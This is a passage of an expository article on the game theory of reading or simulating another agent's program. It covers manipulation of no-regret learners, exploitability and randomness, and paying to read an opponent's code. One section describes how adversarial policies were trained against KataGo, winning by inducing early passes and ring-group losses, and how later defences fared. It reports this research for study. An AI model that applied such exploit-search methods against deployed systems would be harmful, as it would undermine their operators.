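Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove this by describing each algorithm as a menu, the set of long-run outcomes an opponent can bring about through its moves. The menu of a no-swap-regret algorithm contains exactly the outcomes in which the opponent commits to a lottery and the learner best-responds, and mixtures of these outcomes. All no-swap-regret algorithms therefore have the same menu, barring ties in the learner's payoffs, and a reader has no reason to prefer one to another.

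Even a no-swap-regret program leaves the reader in the leader's position, though it stops the reader from getting more than a leader would. If the party whose code is read knows the reader's payoffs, it can often do better with a fixed set of replies, as in the division game.

There are also intermediate choices, in which the learner adds outcomes to the menu by offering a schedule of moves for both sides and falling back on its learning algorithm if the reader departs from it. The larger menu remains Pareto-optimal if each added outcome leaves the learner without regret and gives it a payoff above its security level. Infinitely many algorithms are therefore Pareto-optimal, and the theory doesn't identify one as best. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also cite work on contracts in which both sides gain when the learner runs an algorithm that the other side can manipulate.

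Later work extends the guarantee to games where players have private information or make several moves in sequence, for which ordinary swap regret isn't enough. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) defines "profile swap regret" for such games and proves that an algorithm is safe from manipulation if and only if its average profile swap regret shrinks to zero. The paper also gives an efficient algorithm. Over *T* rounds of a game with *d* dimensions, an opponent playing against it can gain at most on the order of √(*dT*) in total over its payoff as a leader, so the opponent's extra gain per round shrinks to zero.

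A reader may also struggle to fully exploit a weaker algorithm. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) shows that even approximating the best plan against multiplicative weights can be computationally hard. This hardness gives the learner limited protection, because the reader in the three-column game needed only one well-timed switch. In games of pure conflict, *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) constructs explicit plans that drive such learners' regret to within a constant factor of the worst possible.

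These guarantees cover one learner facing one opponent. With two learners, the opponent can get less than its payoff as a leader, as an example in *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) shows. The learners can lose their guarantee too. In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) consider sellers whose pricing algorithms all face the marketplace's owner. Even if every seller runs a no-swap-regret algorithm, the owner may gain by changing its behaviour over time, because the sellers don't share a source of randomness.

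Collina and colleagues construct algorithms that close this gap if all the sellers use them. Each seller still has vanishing swap regret, and in the long run the owner does no better than with a fixed lottery, whatever its payoffs are. But the sellers have to compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. They prove that no algorithms with these two properties can run in polynomial time on all games unless there is a fast randomised method for finding Nash equilibria, and most computer scientists doubt that there is one.

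## Exploitation, and what randomness protects

A driver in Chicken can gain from being read because neither side wants a crash. The players in a zero-sum game, such as rock-paper-scissors or matching pennies, have no such common interest, because whatever one wins the other loses. Being read never helps a player in a zero-sum game.

### Why the read party cannot gain

Every zero-sum game has a value, *v*, which is the reader's average payoff when both sides play as well as possible without reading. By the minimax theorem, the reader has a lottery that earns it at least *v* whatever the read party does. The reader can ignore the other side's code and play this lottery, so it gets at least *v* in any equilibrium. The read party therefore gets at most −*v*, its payoff when nobody reads.

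Kovařík and colleagues prove a version of this in their 2023 paper for a reader that pays for a prediction of the other side's move. Their result holds at any price, even if someone pays the reader to look. That payment comes from outside the game, so the two payoffs no longer add up to zero and the proof has to bound the read party's payoff directly. If the reader doesn't look, it best-responds to the read party's lottery, which leaves the read party at most −*v*. If it looks, it picks the most damaging reply to each move separately, which is at least as bad for the read party as a single reply to all of them.

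In the commitment game, the read party gained because the reader's best response to R also suited the read party. This can't happen in a zero-sum game, where the reader's best response is always the worst one for the read party.

As in rock-paper-scissors, a reader that sees only the probabilities a careful read party assigns to its moves can't push that party's payoff below −*v*, but a reader that sees which move was drawn can.

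The difference can be large. In a guessing game from the same paper, each side picks a whole number from 1 to *N*. The reader wins 1 if the numbers match and loses 1 if they don't. When *N* is 100 and there is no reading, the read party picks at random, so the reader matches it 1% of the time and averages -0.98. A reader that sees the draw wins 1 every time.

In chess and Go, the difference is zero. Both players see the whole board and chance plays no part, so some deterministic strategy is optimal. Publishing the code of a program that plays this strategy would not lower the result it can guarantee.

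### Exploitability

A program that doesn't play optimally can lose to a reader that sees only its lottery. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) defines a program's *exploitability* as how much a best-responding opponent's payoff exceeds the value of the game. For a program that plays the lottery σ, this is the maximum over *a* of u₁(*a*, σ), minus *v*.

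Suppose a rock-paper-scissors program plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The table shows what the reader wins with each move.

| Reader's move | Against rock (1/2) | Against paper (1/4) | Against scissors (1/4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | -1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | -1 | 1/4 |
| **Scissors** | -1 | 1 | 0 | -1/4 |

The best response is paper, which gains an average of 1/4 per round. The value of the game is 0, so the program's exploitability is 1/4. Over 1,000 rounds, a reader that always plays paper has an expected net gain of 250. A program that plays each move with probability 1/3 has an exploitability of 0.

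A reader who sees the draw wins 1 per round. The next table divides this amount into the program's exploitability and the extra gain from seeing the draw.

| Program | Exploitability | Extra from seeing the draw |
|---|---|---|
| **Each move 1/3** | 0 | 1 |
| **Rock 1/2, paper 1/4, scissors 1/4** | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| **Always rock** | 1 | 0 |

The two columns measure different kinds of harm. Exploitability is a weakness that the program has whether or not anyone reads its code. An opponent that has never seen the code can find the weakness by counting moves. After 100 rounds, it will have seen rock about 50 times, compared with about 33 for a program that plays all three moves equally often. Reading the lottery just reveals the weakness sooner, so hiding the code only delays the loss.

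An opponent that reads the random draw can beat even a program with no weakness. The one-third program's next move can't be predicted from past rounds, so an opponent can beat it only by reading the draw.

How well randomness protects a program depends on where its random numbers come from. Many programs compute them from a starting number, called a seed. If the seed is in the code, a reader can repeat the calculation and learn the move in advance. If the program instead takes a number from a physical process just before it moves, the reader can learn only the probability of each move. Kovařík and colleagues argue in their 2024 paper that perfect prediction of an AI system's moves will often be unrealistic, partly because the system may have a source of randomness that the reader can't predict.

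### Bluffing in poker

Poker players have to bluff at a well-chosen rate without letting their opponents know when they are bluffing. A very small version of the game shows how much a poker program would lose from each kind of reading.

Both sides put 1 into the pot. The program gets a high or low card with equal probability, and the reader holds a middle card. The program can either have the cards compared at once or bet 1 more. If it bets, the reader can fold and lose its 1, or call by adding 1, after which the better card wins the pot. The program always bets with the high card, and with the low card it bluffs with probability *b*.

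If the reader calls every bet, the program wins 2 with the high card. With the low card, it loses 2 when it bluffs and 1 when it doesn't, so it averages (1 − *b*)/2 over the two cards. If the reader folds to every bet, the program wins 1 whenever it bets and loses 1 otherwise, so it averages *b*. The reader chooses whichever reply leaves the program with less.

| How often the program bluffs with a low card | Reader's best reply | Program wins per hand | Exploitability |
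|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Fold | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1/3 | Either | 1/3 | 0 |
| 1/2 | Call | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| Always | Call | 0 | 1/3 |

A program that bluffs with a low card one third of the time can reveal that probability and still win an average of 1/3 per hand. But suppose the reader also knows the random draw that decides whether the program would bluff with a low card. Without knowing the card, the reader can then call when the program would bluff and fold otherwise, and the program averages 0 in both cases. The program's entire profit therefore depends on keeping the draw private.

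Real poker is far too large for a table like this. According to Wang and colleagues, researchers can calculate a program's exploitability exactly in some smaller games. For some poker variants, Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling (2017) used a search to find a lower bound on exploitability. Such a search looks for any reply that beats the program, and the best reply wins at least as much as the one it finds.

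### Patrols that attackers can watch

The ARMOR patrols at Los Angeles International Airport are also randomized, and attackers can watch them. Suppose two roads lead into an airport. An attack by the first road is worth 3 to the attacker, and an attack by the second is worth 1. The police can put a checkpoint on one road each day, and an attacker who runs into it gets 0. The police lose whatever the attacker gains.

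If the checkpoint is on the first road with probability *p*, the attacker expects 3(1 − *p*) from the first road and *p* from the second. The police do best by setting *p* to 3/4, which makes these equal.

| Schedule | Attacker's best plan after watching | Attacker gets |
|---|---|---|
| Always the first road | Use the second road | 1 |
| A fair coin toss each day | Use the first road | 1.5 |
| The first road with probability 3/4, drawn each day | Use either road | 0.75 |
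| The first road for three days, then the second for one, repeated | Wait for the fourth day and use the first road | 3 |

The last two schedules put the checkpoint on the first road equally often. But an attacker who has worked out the repeating pattern knows where the checkpoint will be each day, just as if they had seen the result of the draw. The attacker also gets to choose the day, so the repeating schedule is even worse for the police than never covering the second road. With a fresh draw every day, the police could announce the 3/4 probability and the attacker would still expect only 0.75.

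Few real patrols are games of pure conflict, because police and attackers value targets differently. The police may therefore gain from being observed, as leaders generally do, if the attacker sees only the lottery and not the patrol it selects.

### A secret that both sides need

Reading the draw can also hurt the reader. Kovařík and colleagues give an example in which the reader proposes a joint start-up to the read party. If the read party accepts, the business succeeds and each side gets 100. The read party puts its profit in a savings account protected by a four-letter password. The reader can then leave the account alone or try one password.

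| After the start-up succeeds | Reader gets | Read party gets |
|---|---|---|
| The reader leaves the account alone | 100 | 100 |
| The reader guesses correctly and steals the money | 200 | -10 |
| The reader guesses wrongly and goes to jail | -999 | 123 |

There are 456,976 possible passwords, so a reader that can't predict the password leaves the account alone and the two sides do business. Guessing is worthwhile only for a reader that is more than about 92% sure of the password. A reader that can easily learn the password gains 100 by stealing. The read party expects this and turns the proposal down, so both sides lose the 100 they would have earned.

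As in the commitment game, the reader would be better off if it couldn't read. Promising not to look doesn't help, because the other side can't check what the reader's program does.

If the reader can see only the lottery, it learns only that the password is random, so the start-up goes ahead. Kovařík and colleagues (2024) use this idea to prove that in some games, reading the lottery allows an equilibrium that is better for both sides than any equilibrium without reading, while reading the draw does not.

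Their proof starts from a trust game in which Alice can also lend the money with safeguards. Safeguards reduce both sides' profit to 10 if Bob's robot cooperates, and they limit her loss to 25 if it defects. When Alice reads the lottery, the robot can cooperate as little as about 88% of the time before she switches to the safeguards, which would earn Bob less. At that rate she makes about 5.9 on average and Bob makes about 29.4, compared with 0 each without reading. (These figures leave out the cost of reading.)

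Kovařík and colleagues then add two rules. Either side can refuse to play, which gives each -200. If they do play, Bob must lock everything he has earned above -200 behind one of three passwords, and Alice can try to guess it. A correct guess transfers the money to her, plus 1 more from Bob. A wrong guess costs her twice what a correct one would have earned.

If Alice reads only the lottery, a random guess loses money on average, so she leaves the account alone and the profitable deal is still possible. If she reads the draw, she always guesses correctly. After a successful deal worth 20 to Bob, the theft leaves him with -201, 1 less than he gets by refusing to play. When reading is cheap, he therefore almost always refuses and both get about -200, whereas both would get 0 if Alice could not read at all.

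### Attacks on Go programs

The best-documented attacks on a fixed program come from Go. An opponent would gain nothing from reading an optimal Go program's code, so these attacks show the effect of weaknesses in a program's play, not of predictable random choices. Wang and colleagues point out that such weaknesses must exist, because Go is too complex for any program to play optimally.

Their target was KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, which had learned by playing against itself. The attackers could run KataGo's neural network on any position but could not see its weights. KataGo received no information about the attackers, so the access was one-way, although the attackers ran the program rather than reading its code.

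Wang and colleagues trained an attacking program against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves, and when it planned ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without looking ahead. Training it took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points.

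They then gave KataGo a rule against passing early and trained a second attacker, which tricked KataGo into losing large ring-shaped groups of stones. The attacker won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search. It also won 95.7% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which they estimate makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move without the passing rule, it still lost 72% of games.

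If the players alternate colours, perfect players would each win half of their games. A win rate of 95.7% would therefore mean that KataGo's exploitability at that setting was at least about 46 percentage points. Finbarr Timbers and colleagues (2022) found a similar weakness in a replica of AlphaZero, another program that learns by playing itself. Their attacker won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when the replica searched 800 positions per move.

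The attackers that beat KataGo lose to human amateurs, so a program can be highly exploitable and still be very strong in ordinary play. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). But he had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points according to a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

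Access to KataGo was important for finding its weakness but much less important for exploiting it. Human experts learned the ring attack and consistently beat several top programs with it, without a computer's help. The attack also worked against Go programs that Wang and colleagues had not trained it on. In a livestream described in 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), the former world champion Ke Jie said people can now beat the best programs by deliberately playing chaotic, bad-looking moves.

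Predicting the program during the game can still help a lot. Against KataGo searching 8 positions per move, the first attacker won 88% of games when it simulated KataGo's search exactly, but only 15% when its prediction left out the search.

### Defending a program that attackers can test

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was to include examples of the ring attack in training, which KataGo's developer had begun doing in December 2022. The second was a more thorough version of this, with nine rounds in which an attacker learned to beat the program and the program then learned to beat the attacker. The third was to build a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the usual type caused the weakness.

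They then trained a new attacker against each defended program. The table shows each attacker's win rate when the defended program searched 65,536 positions per move.

| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on examples of the attack (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three of these attackers used some form of the ring attack. Another attacker found a different weakness in the December 2023 version of KataGo, which it got to give away two stones needlessly. This attacker won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but it did less well against deeper search.

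The defences did make attacks harder. Tseng and colleagues trained one attacker against the nine-round program, using less than 5% of the computing used to train that program. The attacker won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. When the attacker played without searching ahead, and so without predicting the program's replies, its win rate against the 512-position version fell to 13%.

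Beating an attacker that has stopped learning was much easier. In the nine-round defence, the program quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against each attacker it trained on. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to beat them. But once the developer releases a fixed program, an attacker can keep learning until it finds something that works, and the program can't adapt.

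Because the weakness survived the change of network, Tseng and colleagues suspect that it comes from the way these programs learn. A program that only plays against itself never meets an opponent that reasons differently, so self-play may never expose its misjudgment of ring-shaped groups. Adding randomness to its moves would probably not help much, because the program would still misjudge these groups.

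Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a much wider range of attacks, or using methods that look for an equilibrium directly, such as the one behind a program that beat professional poker players. Another possibility is to keep updating the program while attackers learn to beat it. The program would then no longer be a fixed commitment, so an attacker could not count on facing the version it had trained against.

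## When reading costs something

Beating KataGo took the attackers a lot of computing time, and predicting any program takes some effort. Even a tiny cost of reading creates a puzzle. Suppose the read party in the trust game always cooperates and the reader is sure of it. The reader would learn nothing new by reading, so it trusts without looking. But a read party that expects this does better to submit code that keeps the money. The reader can foresee that too, so it walks out and both get 0, just as if it couldn't read.

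A reader that always read would meet only cooperators, and it would then do better to skip reading and save the cost. In any equilibrium where the two sides do business, the reader must sometimes read and the other side must sometimes cheat.

### The trust game with a price on reading

Kovařík and colleagues modeled this in a 2023 paper. Their *simulation game* adds one move to the base game. The reader can pay a price *c* to learn exactly what the read party will do, and then best-respond. If the read party randomizes, the reader sees the action drawn, not just the probabilities. The read party doesn't know whether the reader will pay, and its program can't react to being read. With *c* = 2, the extra move adds a third row to the trust game's payoff table.

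| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust** | 20, 20 | -100, 100 |
| **Walk out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Read, then best-respond** | 18, 20 | -2, 0 |

Let *d* be the probability that the read party defects. Trusting blindly gives the reader 20(1 − *d*) − 100*d*, or 20 − 120*d*. Reading gives it 20(1 − *d*) − 2, or 18 − 20*d*. The two are equal when *d* is 0.02. The reader would never read if the read party defected less often than that, and would never trust blindly if the read party defected more often.

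The read party gets 20 by cooperating, whether or not the reader reads its code. If it defects, it gets 100 when the reader trusts it without reading and 0 when the reader reads. If the reader reads with probability *r*, the expected payoff from defecting is 100(1 − *r*), which equals 20 when *r* is 4/5.

In equilibrium, the party whose code can be read defects 2% of the time. The reader reads that code 80% of the time and otherwise trusts without reading. The reader's average payoff is 17.6, and the other party's is 20. Over 1,000 encounters, the reader would pay for 800 readings and meet about 20 defectors. It would catch 16 of them and lose its money to the other 4.

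A cost of reading makes trust possible but doesn't guarantee it. The old outcome, in which the reader walks out without reading, is still an equilibrium if the read party almost always defects. Reading a program that cooperates with probability *p* earns the reader 20*p* − 2, so this equilibrium requires *p* to be at most 10%. When neither side can read the other's code, the same player walks out in equilibria with *p* as high as 5/6.

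### Why cheaper reading does not mean more reading

The value of reading is the difference between what the reader earns by replying to each move separately and what it earns by giving one reply to the whole lottery. If the read party plays move *b* with probability σ(*b*), the value is

V(σ) = Σ σ(*b*) max over *a* of u₁(*a*, *b*) − max over *a* of Σ σ(*b*) u₁(*a*, *b*).

Against a read party that defects 2% of the time, a reader that knows each move earns 0.98 × 20, or 19.6, before subtracting the cost of reading. A reader that doesn't know earns 17.6 by trusting. Reading is therefore worth 2, which equals its cost. Kovařík and colleagues prove that the value of reading equals its cost in any simulation game where the reader reads with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. The reader would always read if reading were worth more than it cost, and would never read if it were worth less.

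In the trust game, a player who trusts without reading the other's code loses 100 whenever the other defects, a loss that reading would have prevented. The other player must therefore defect with probability *c*/100 for reading to be worth its cost, *c*.

| Price of reading | Read party defects | Reader reads | Reader gets | Read party gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 80% | 19.4 | 20 |
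| 2 | 2% | 80% | 17.6 | 20 |
| 10 | 10% | 80% | 8 | 20 |
| 16 | 16% | 80% | 0.8 | 20 |
| 17 | at least 1/6 | never | 0 | 0 |

The reader reads just as often when reading costs 0.5 as when it costs 16, because it has to read often enough to deter the other player from always defecting, and that player's payoffs don't depend on what the reader pays. When reading costs less, the other player becomes more honest.

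Kovařík and colleagues prove that, for any base game, a finite number of breakpoints divide the range of reading costs into intervals. Within an interval, the reader's strategy in a given equilibrium can stay fixed as the cost changes, while the read party's probabilities change linearly. In the trust game, reading is worth at most 16⅔, which happens when the read party defects with probability 1/6. That value is a breakpoint because the reader never reads at a higher cost.

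Raising the price of reading by 1 lowers the reader's expected payoff by 1.2. Of this, 0.8 comes from paying the price, which the reader does 80% of the time, and 0.4 comes from additional defections. The read party loses nothing until the price passes the breakpoint of 16⅔. A read party that wants business therefore has a strong reason to make its code easy enough to read that the price falls below 16⅔, but no reason of its own to make it easier than that.

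The player whose code is read could also offer to pay for the inspection. Kovařík and colleagues (2024) doubt that this could bring the reader's cost down to zero, because the reader would be tempted to put in less effort and keep some of the money.

### What holds in other games

The main positive theorem in the 2023 paper covers generalised trust games, where both players benefit if the read party can commit. If the cost of reading is low enough, every such game has an equilibrium in which the reader sometimes reads and both players do strictly better than in any equilibrium without reading. The theorem also requires that whenever the reader has two equally good replies to a move, the read party values those replies equally too.

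The proof generalises the calculation above. It starts from the outcome the read party would commit to, which is (20, 20) in the trust game. This outcome can't be an equilibrium of the base game, because both players prefer it to every equilibrium. The reader is best-responding, so the read party must be able to gain by deviating. It deviates just often enough to make reading worth the cost, and the reader reads just often enough to remove the gain from deviating. As the cost of reading approaches zero, so does the frequency of deviation, and the payoffs approach those of the committed outcome.

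The odds of reading equal the read party's gain from deviating when the reader doesn't look, divided by its loss from deviating when the reader does. In the trust game the gain is 80 and the loss is 20, so the odds are 4 to 1. If the read party has several such deviations, the reader has to read often enough to deter the one with the highest ratio.

Paying to read can leave the reader worse off. In the commitment game, the read party prefers to commit to R, and the reader's best reply is U. If the read party switches to L, it gets 3 instead of 2 from a reader that plays U without looking, but only 1 from a reader that looks. This gain and loss are equal, so in the equilibrium with reading, the reader reads half of the time. At a price of 0.2, the read party plays L 10% of the time, and the reader gets 0.9 while the read party gets 2. In the equilibrium without reading, the reader gets 2 and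 the read party gets 1. This remains an equilibrium at every positive price.

An equilibrium of the base game survives exactly when reading costs at least as much as the reader would gain from it in that equilibrium. If the player whose code is read always makes the same move, the reader gains nothing, so the equilibrium survives even when reading is free. In Chicken, both lopsided outcomes, (4, 1) and (1, 4), therefore survive at any cost, including zero. The equilibrium in which both drivers toss coins disappears if reading costs less than 0.5, because reading the other driver's draw would raise the reader's average payoff from 2 to 2.5.

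An intermediate cost of reading can also be best. Kovařík and colleagues construct a game that can profit both players but is unfair to the reader if it never reads and unfair to the other player if the reader always reads. Since either player can refuse to play, neither profits unless reading costs something, but not so much that the reader never does it.

How hard the equilibria are to compute depends on ties in the payoffs. If the payoffs are drawn at random, ties have probability zero. Without ties, when the price of reading is above zero and below the first breakpoint, each equilibrium has either no randomisation or both players mixing between just two options. A computer can find all of these equilibria in time proportional to the number of cells in the payoff table. This is much easier than finding the equilibria of an ordinary game, because the reader's extra move limits which strategies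 can be stable.

With ties, the problem can be as hard as solving an arbitrary game. Kovařík and colleagues show this by turning any given game into a slightly larger one whose equilibria, when the price of reading is below 1/3, correspond to those of the original. They also prove that it is co-NP-hard to decide whether reading adds an equilibrium that is at least as good for both players as every existing one. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any co-NP-hard problem. Listing what happens at every price can also take a long time, since a game with *n* moves on each side can have at least 2ⁿ breakpoints, which is over a million when *n* is 20.

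Ties are common in practice. The trust game has one, because walking out gives both sides 0 whatever the read party would have done. Games with several steps often have such ties, because later choices don't matter once the game has ended. The fast method therefore covers almost all payoff tables in the mathematical sense, but not all the games people would want to analyse.

### Why trust collapses when the reader sees only the lottery

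All of these results assume that the reader sees the program actually drawn from the other player's mixed strategy. Kovařík and colleagues (2024) instead let the reader pay a cost to see only the mixed strategy.

The table shows the reader's payoff from reading and then trusting as the party whose code is read becomes slightly less reliable. Each payoff includes the deduction for reading, which is still 2.

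| Program cooperates | Reader gets | Read party gets |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18 | 20 |
| 99% | 16.8 | 20.8 |
| 85% | 0 | 32 |
| 83⅓% | -2 | 33.3 |

Like Parfit's hitchhiker, the read party gains each time it lowers its probability of cooperating a little more, because the reader still trusts it. At 85%, the reader's average profit from trusting is 2, which just equals the cost of reading.

The read party can cooperate even less often than this, down to 5/6 of the time (83⅓%), where trusting is only just acceptable. By the time the reader decides whether to trust, it has already paid the 2 and can't get it back. Trusting an 84% cooperator earns it 0.8 and walking out earns it nothing, so it trusts, even though it loses money overall by reading.

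The reader can work out before paying that reading isn't worth the price. If it ever reads, no read party will submit a program that cooperates more than 5/6 of the time, because a less reliable one would earn more from every reader that trusts it. Any program the reader might find is then worth at most 0 to it, and reading costs 2, so it never pays. A read party that expects its code to go unread defects whenever there is any chance of trust, so the reader walks out.

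Mixing reliable and unreliable programs can't restore the deal, since the argument applies to every program in the mixture. Lowering the cost of reading doesn't help either, because even at 0.01 the reader still loses that amount by reading.

Reading the draw prevents all this, because a less reliable program then loses the deal whenever it is about to defect.

The same collapse happens in other games. Kovařík and colleagues prove that if the read party's program sees the reader's move before replying, paying to read the lottery never creates an equilibrium that is better for both players. They assume that the program never picks a reply when another would be better for both. A program that sees the reader's move can respond harshly to every move except the one it wants. The reader then has no good alternative, so the program can reduce the reader's payoff from that move to the security level.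 The result covers the trust game because the read party's choice matters only after the reader has trusted it.

The reader also has no reason to give up any payoff to read the code when it moves first in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The other player's best program answers cooperation with cooperation a third of the time, which gives the reader an expected payoff of 0, but the reader can also get 0 by defecting without reading the code.

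### Partial trust

The read party could lower its reliability to 5/6 because the reader's only alternative to trusting it was to walk out. Kovařík and colleagues also let the reader lend with the safeguards from the password example, which they call partial trust. For example, the reader might register the business in a country with higher taxes and safer banks.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
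| **Walk out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Partial trust** | 10, 10 | -25, 25 |
| **Full trust** | 20, 20 | -100, 100 |

If the program cooperates with probability *p*, the reader earns 120*p* − 100 from full trust and 35*p* − 25 from partial trust. These payoffs are equal, at about 5.9, when *p* is 75/85, or about 88.2%. Below that, a reader that has read the code switches to partial trust. The read party's payoff then falls from about 29.4 to about 11.8, so it has a good reason not to lower *p* below 88.2%.

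This leaves the reader with a gain that can make reading worthwhile. But if the other player always submitted a program that cooperates 88.2% of the time, the reader wouldn't need to read it. So in equilibrium the other player usually submits that program but sometimes submits one that always defects, and the reader either reads the code or chooses partial trust without reading it.

The probabilities follow from indifference, as before. Let *m* be the probability that the read party submits the defector. Against the reliable program, reading and blind partial trust both earn the reader about 5.9, before subtracting the 2 that reading takes from the reader's payoff. Against the defector, reading avoids a loss of 25. The reader is therefore indifferent when 25*m* = 2, so *m* is 8%.

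The read party's two programs must also earn the same amount. If the reader reads with probability *r*, the reliable program averages 29.4*r* + 11.8(1 − *r*). The defector gets nothing when the reader reads its code and 25 when the reader doesn't, so it averages 25(1 − *r*). The two averages are equal when *r* is about 31%. The reader then averages 0.92 × 5.9 − 2, or about 3.4, and the read party averages 0.69 × 25, or about 17.2.

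Both sides do better than the 0 they get without reading, but both would do better still if the reader could see the draw. The equilibrium at 17.6 and 20 still exists in the game with partial trust, because blind partial trust would earn the reader only 9.3 in that equilibrium.

The read party loses by keeping its draw private because only 31% of readers look at its program. A reader that has read the 88.2% program gives the read party 29.4, which is more than 20, but the rest choose partial trust. Lowering the cost of reading doesn't help, since the reader's probabilities stay the same. Even when the cost is close to zero, the read party gets 17.2 instead of the 29.4 it would get from a reader that always looked.

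The equilibrium also needs a lower price. The reader's payoff is about 5.9 − 1.24*c*, which reaches 0 at a price of about 4.8. When the reader sees the draw, reading can still pay at prices up to about 14.3. (That is less than the 16⅔ of the plain trust game, because partial trust gives the reader a safer way to trust blindly.)

This works only if the program cannot tell partial trust from full trust. Otherwise it could always defect against partial trust, making that option worthless, and then lower its reliability against full trust to 5/6 again.

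Partial trust must also offer a better ratio of possible gain to possible loss than full trust. Here partial trust gains 10 or loses 25, a ratio of 0.4, while full trust gains 20 or loses 100, a ratio of 0.2. If partial trust instead lost 50, it would be no better than tossing a coin to decide between full trust and walking out. Both kinds of trust would then stop being profitable once the read party's probability of honoring trust fell to 5/6, and the read party would lower it to that point.

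Kovařík and colleagues prove that reading the lottery helps both sides in a broad class of games with several levels of trust. At least one level must have a better ratio than full trust, and the read party's payoff from cooperating under full trust must be high enough compared with the others. More trust must also increase both sides' profit from cooperation and the reader's loss from defection.

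Reading the lottery can also help when the two sides have to coordinate as well as trust each other. In one example, each side picks one of two projects or stays out. Staying out gives 1. Picking different projects gives nothing, and picking the same one leads to a trust game. If the reader then walks out, it gets 9 from the first project or 10 from the second, and the read party loses 99. Without reading, both stay out. The read party would defect against a trusting reader, so the reader would walk out, and the read party stays out to avoid that loss.

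Suppose reading the lottery reduces the reader's payoff by 0.9. The read party then goes to the second project 90% of the time and to the first 10% of the time, with programs that cooperate slightly more than 90% of the time. The reader reads about 99% of the time and otherwise goes to the second project. The payoffs are about 9 and 21.7. The read party still lowers its probability of cooperating until the reader is indifferent between trusting and walking out. Reading is nevertheless worthwhile because the reader learns which project to go to.

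### Costly observation in economics

Economists have studied the same puzzle in Stackelberg games, where the leader's advantage depends on the follower seeing its move. Vardy (2004), in *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, studied followers that must pay to look. In equilibria without randomisation, any cost, however small, eliminates the entire value of commitment. If the players can randomise and the cost is low enough, there is also an equilibrium in which the leader keeps its whole advantage.

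The small two-firm game in Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, shows both results. The firm being read chooses the column and can produce a normal or a large quantity. The reader can produce a normal or a small one.

| | Normal | Large |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal** | 6, 6 | 1, 4 |
| **Small** | 4, 10 | 2, 7 |

Without reading, both firms produce the normal quantity and get 6. If reading is free and the reader always looks, the read firm commits to the large quantity and gets 7, while the reader gets 2.

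If reading costs 0.2, the outcome (6, 6) is an equilibrium, because a reader that expects the normal quantity has no reason to look. In another equilibrium, the read firm produces the large quantity 90% of the time, and the reader looks three quarters of the time and produces the small quantity when it doesn't look. The read firm still averages 7. The reader averages 2.2, slightly more than when reading is free, because the read firm sometimes produces less to keep the reader looking. If reading costs more than 2/3, the reader never looks, and (6, 6) is the only equilibrium.

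The theory doesn't determine which equilibrium people will play. Morgan and Várdy tested this in a laboratory in 2004. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer report that leaders in that experiment kept their advantage when the cost of looking was low and lost it when the cost was high. So a small cost didn't lead players to the equilibrium without reading. The experiment also suggests that the mixed equilibria of simulation games matter in practice, although it tested people choosing moves, not programs.

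Morgan and Várdy's later result is much less encouraging for leaders. *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013) shows that in many standard games, when looking has a small cost, both players get exactly what they would get if the follower could never look. These games include the usual models of firms that choose quantities and of firms that sell slightly different products and choose prices.

These firms, however, can choose any quantity or price, so they have no reason to randomise. In the earlier market, where the price is 12 minus the total quantity, the read firm could toss a coin between 5 and 7 units to give the reader a reason to look. Against a reader that looks, either quantity earns the read firm 17.5, while 6 units would earn it 18. Producing 6 units also earns more than the coin toss against a reader that doesn't look. The read firm therefore always has a single best quantity. The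 reader can work out what it is without paying to look, so both firms go back to producing 4 units and earn 16 each.

The firm whose code is read loses the 2 it gained as leader. The reader's profit rises by 7 from the 9 it earned as a follower. When the firms choose prices instead, the reader earns 25 as a follower and the other firm earns 18. A tiny cost of looking then hurts both firms, especially the reader. Both would benefit if the reader had to look, or if somebody else paid the cost.

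Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, find the same collapse in contests, where two sides spend money to improve their chances of winning a prize. In lobbying, for example, a group can find out how much its rival has spent but not how well the spending has worked. But in tournaments, a player can pay to see the result of its rival's effort, as when a long jumper learns how far the previous competitor jumped. Luck affects the distance, so looking is useful even if the second jumper knows exactly how hard the first one tried. If the cost of looking is low enough, the first jumper keeps the whole advantage of going first.

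The collapse in contests also depends on the follower having to observe either everything or nothing. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse (2024) lets the follower choose how precise a signal to pay for, and finds an equilibrium with randomisation that fully preserves the value of commitment.

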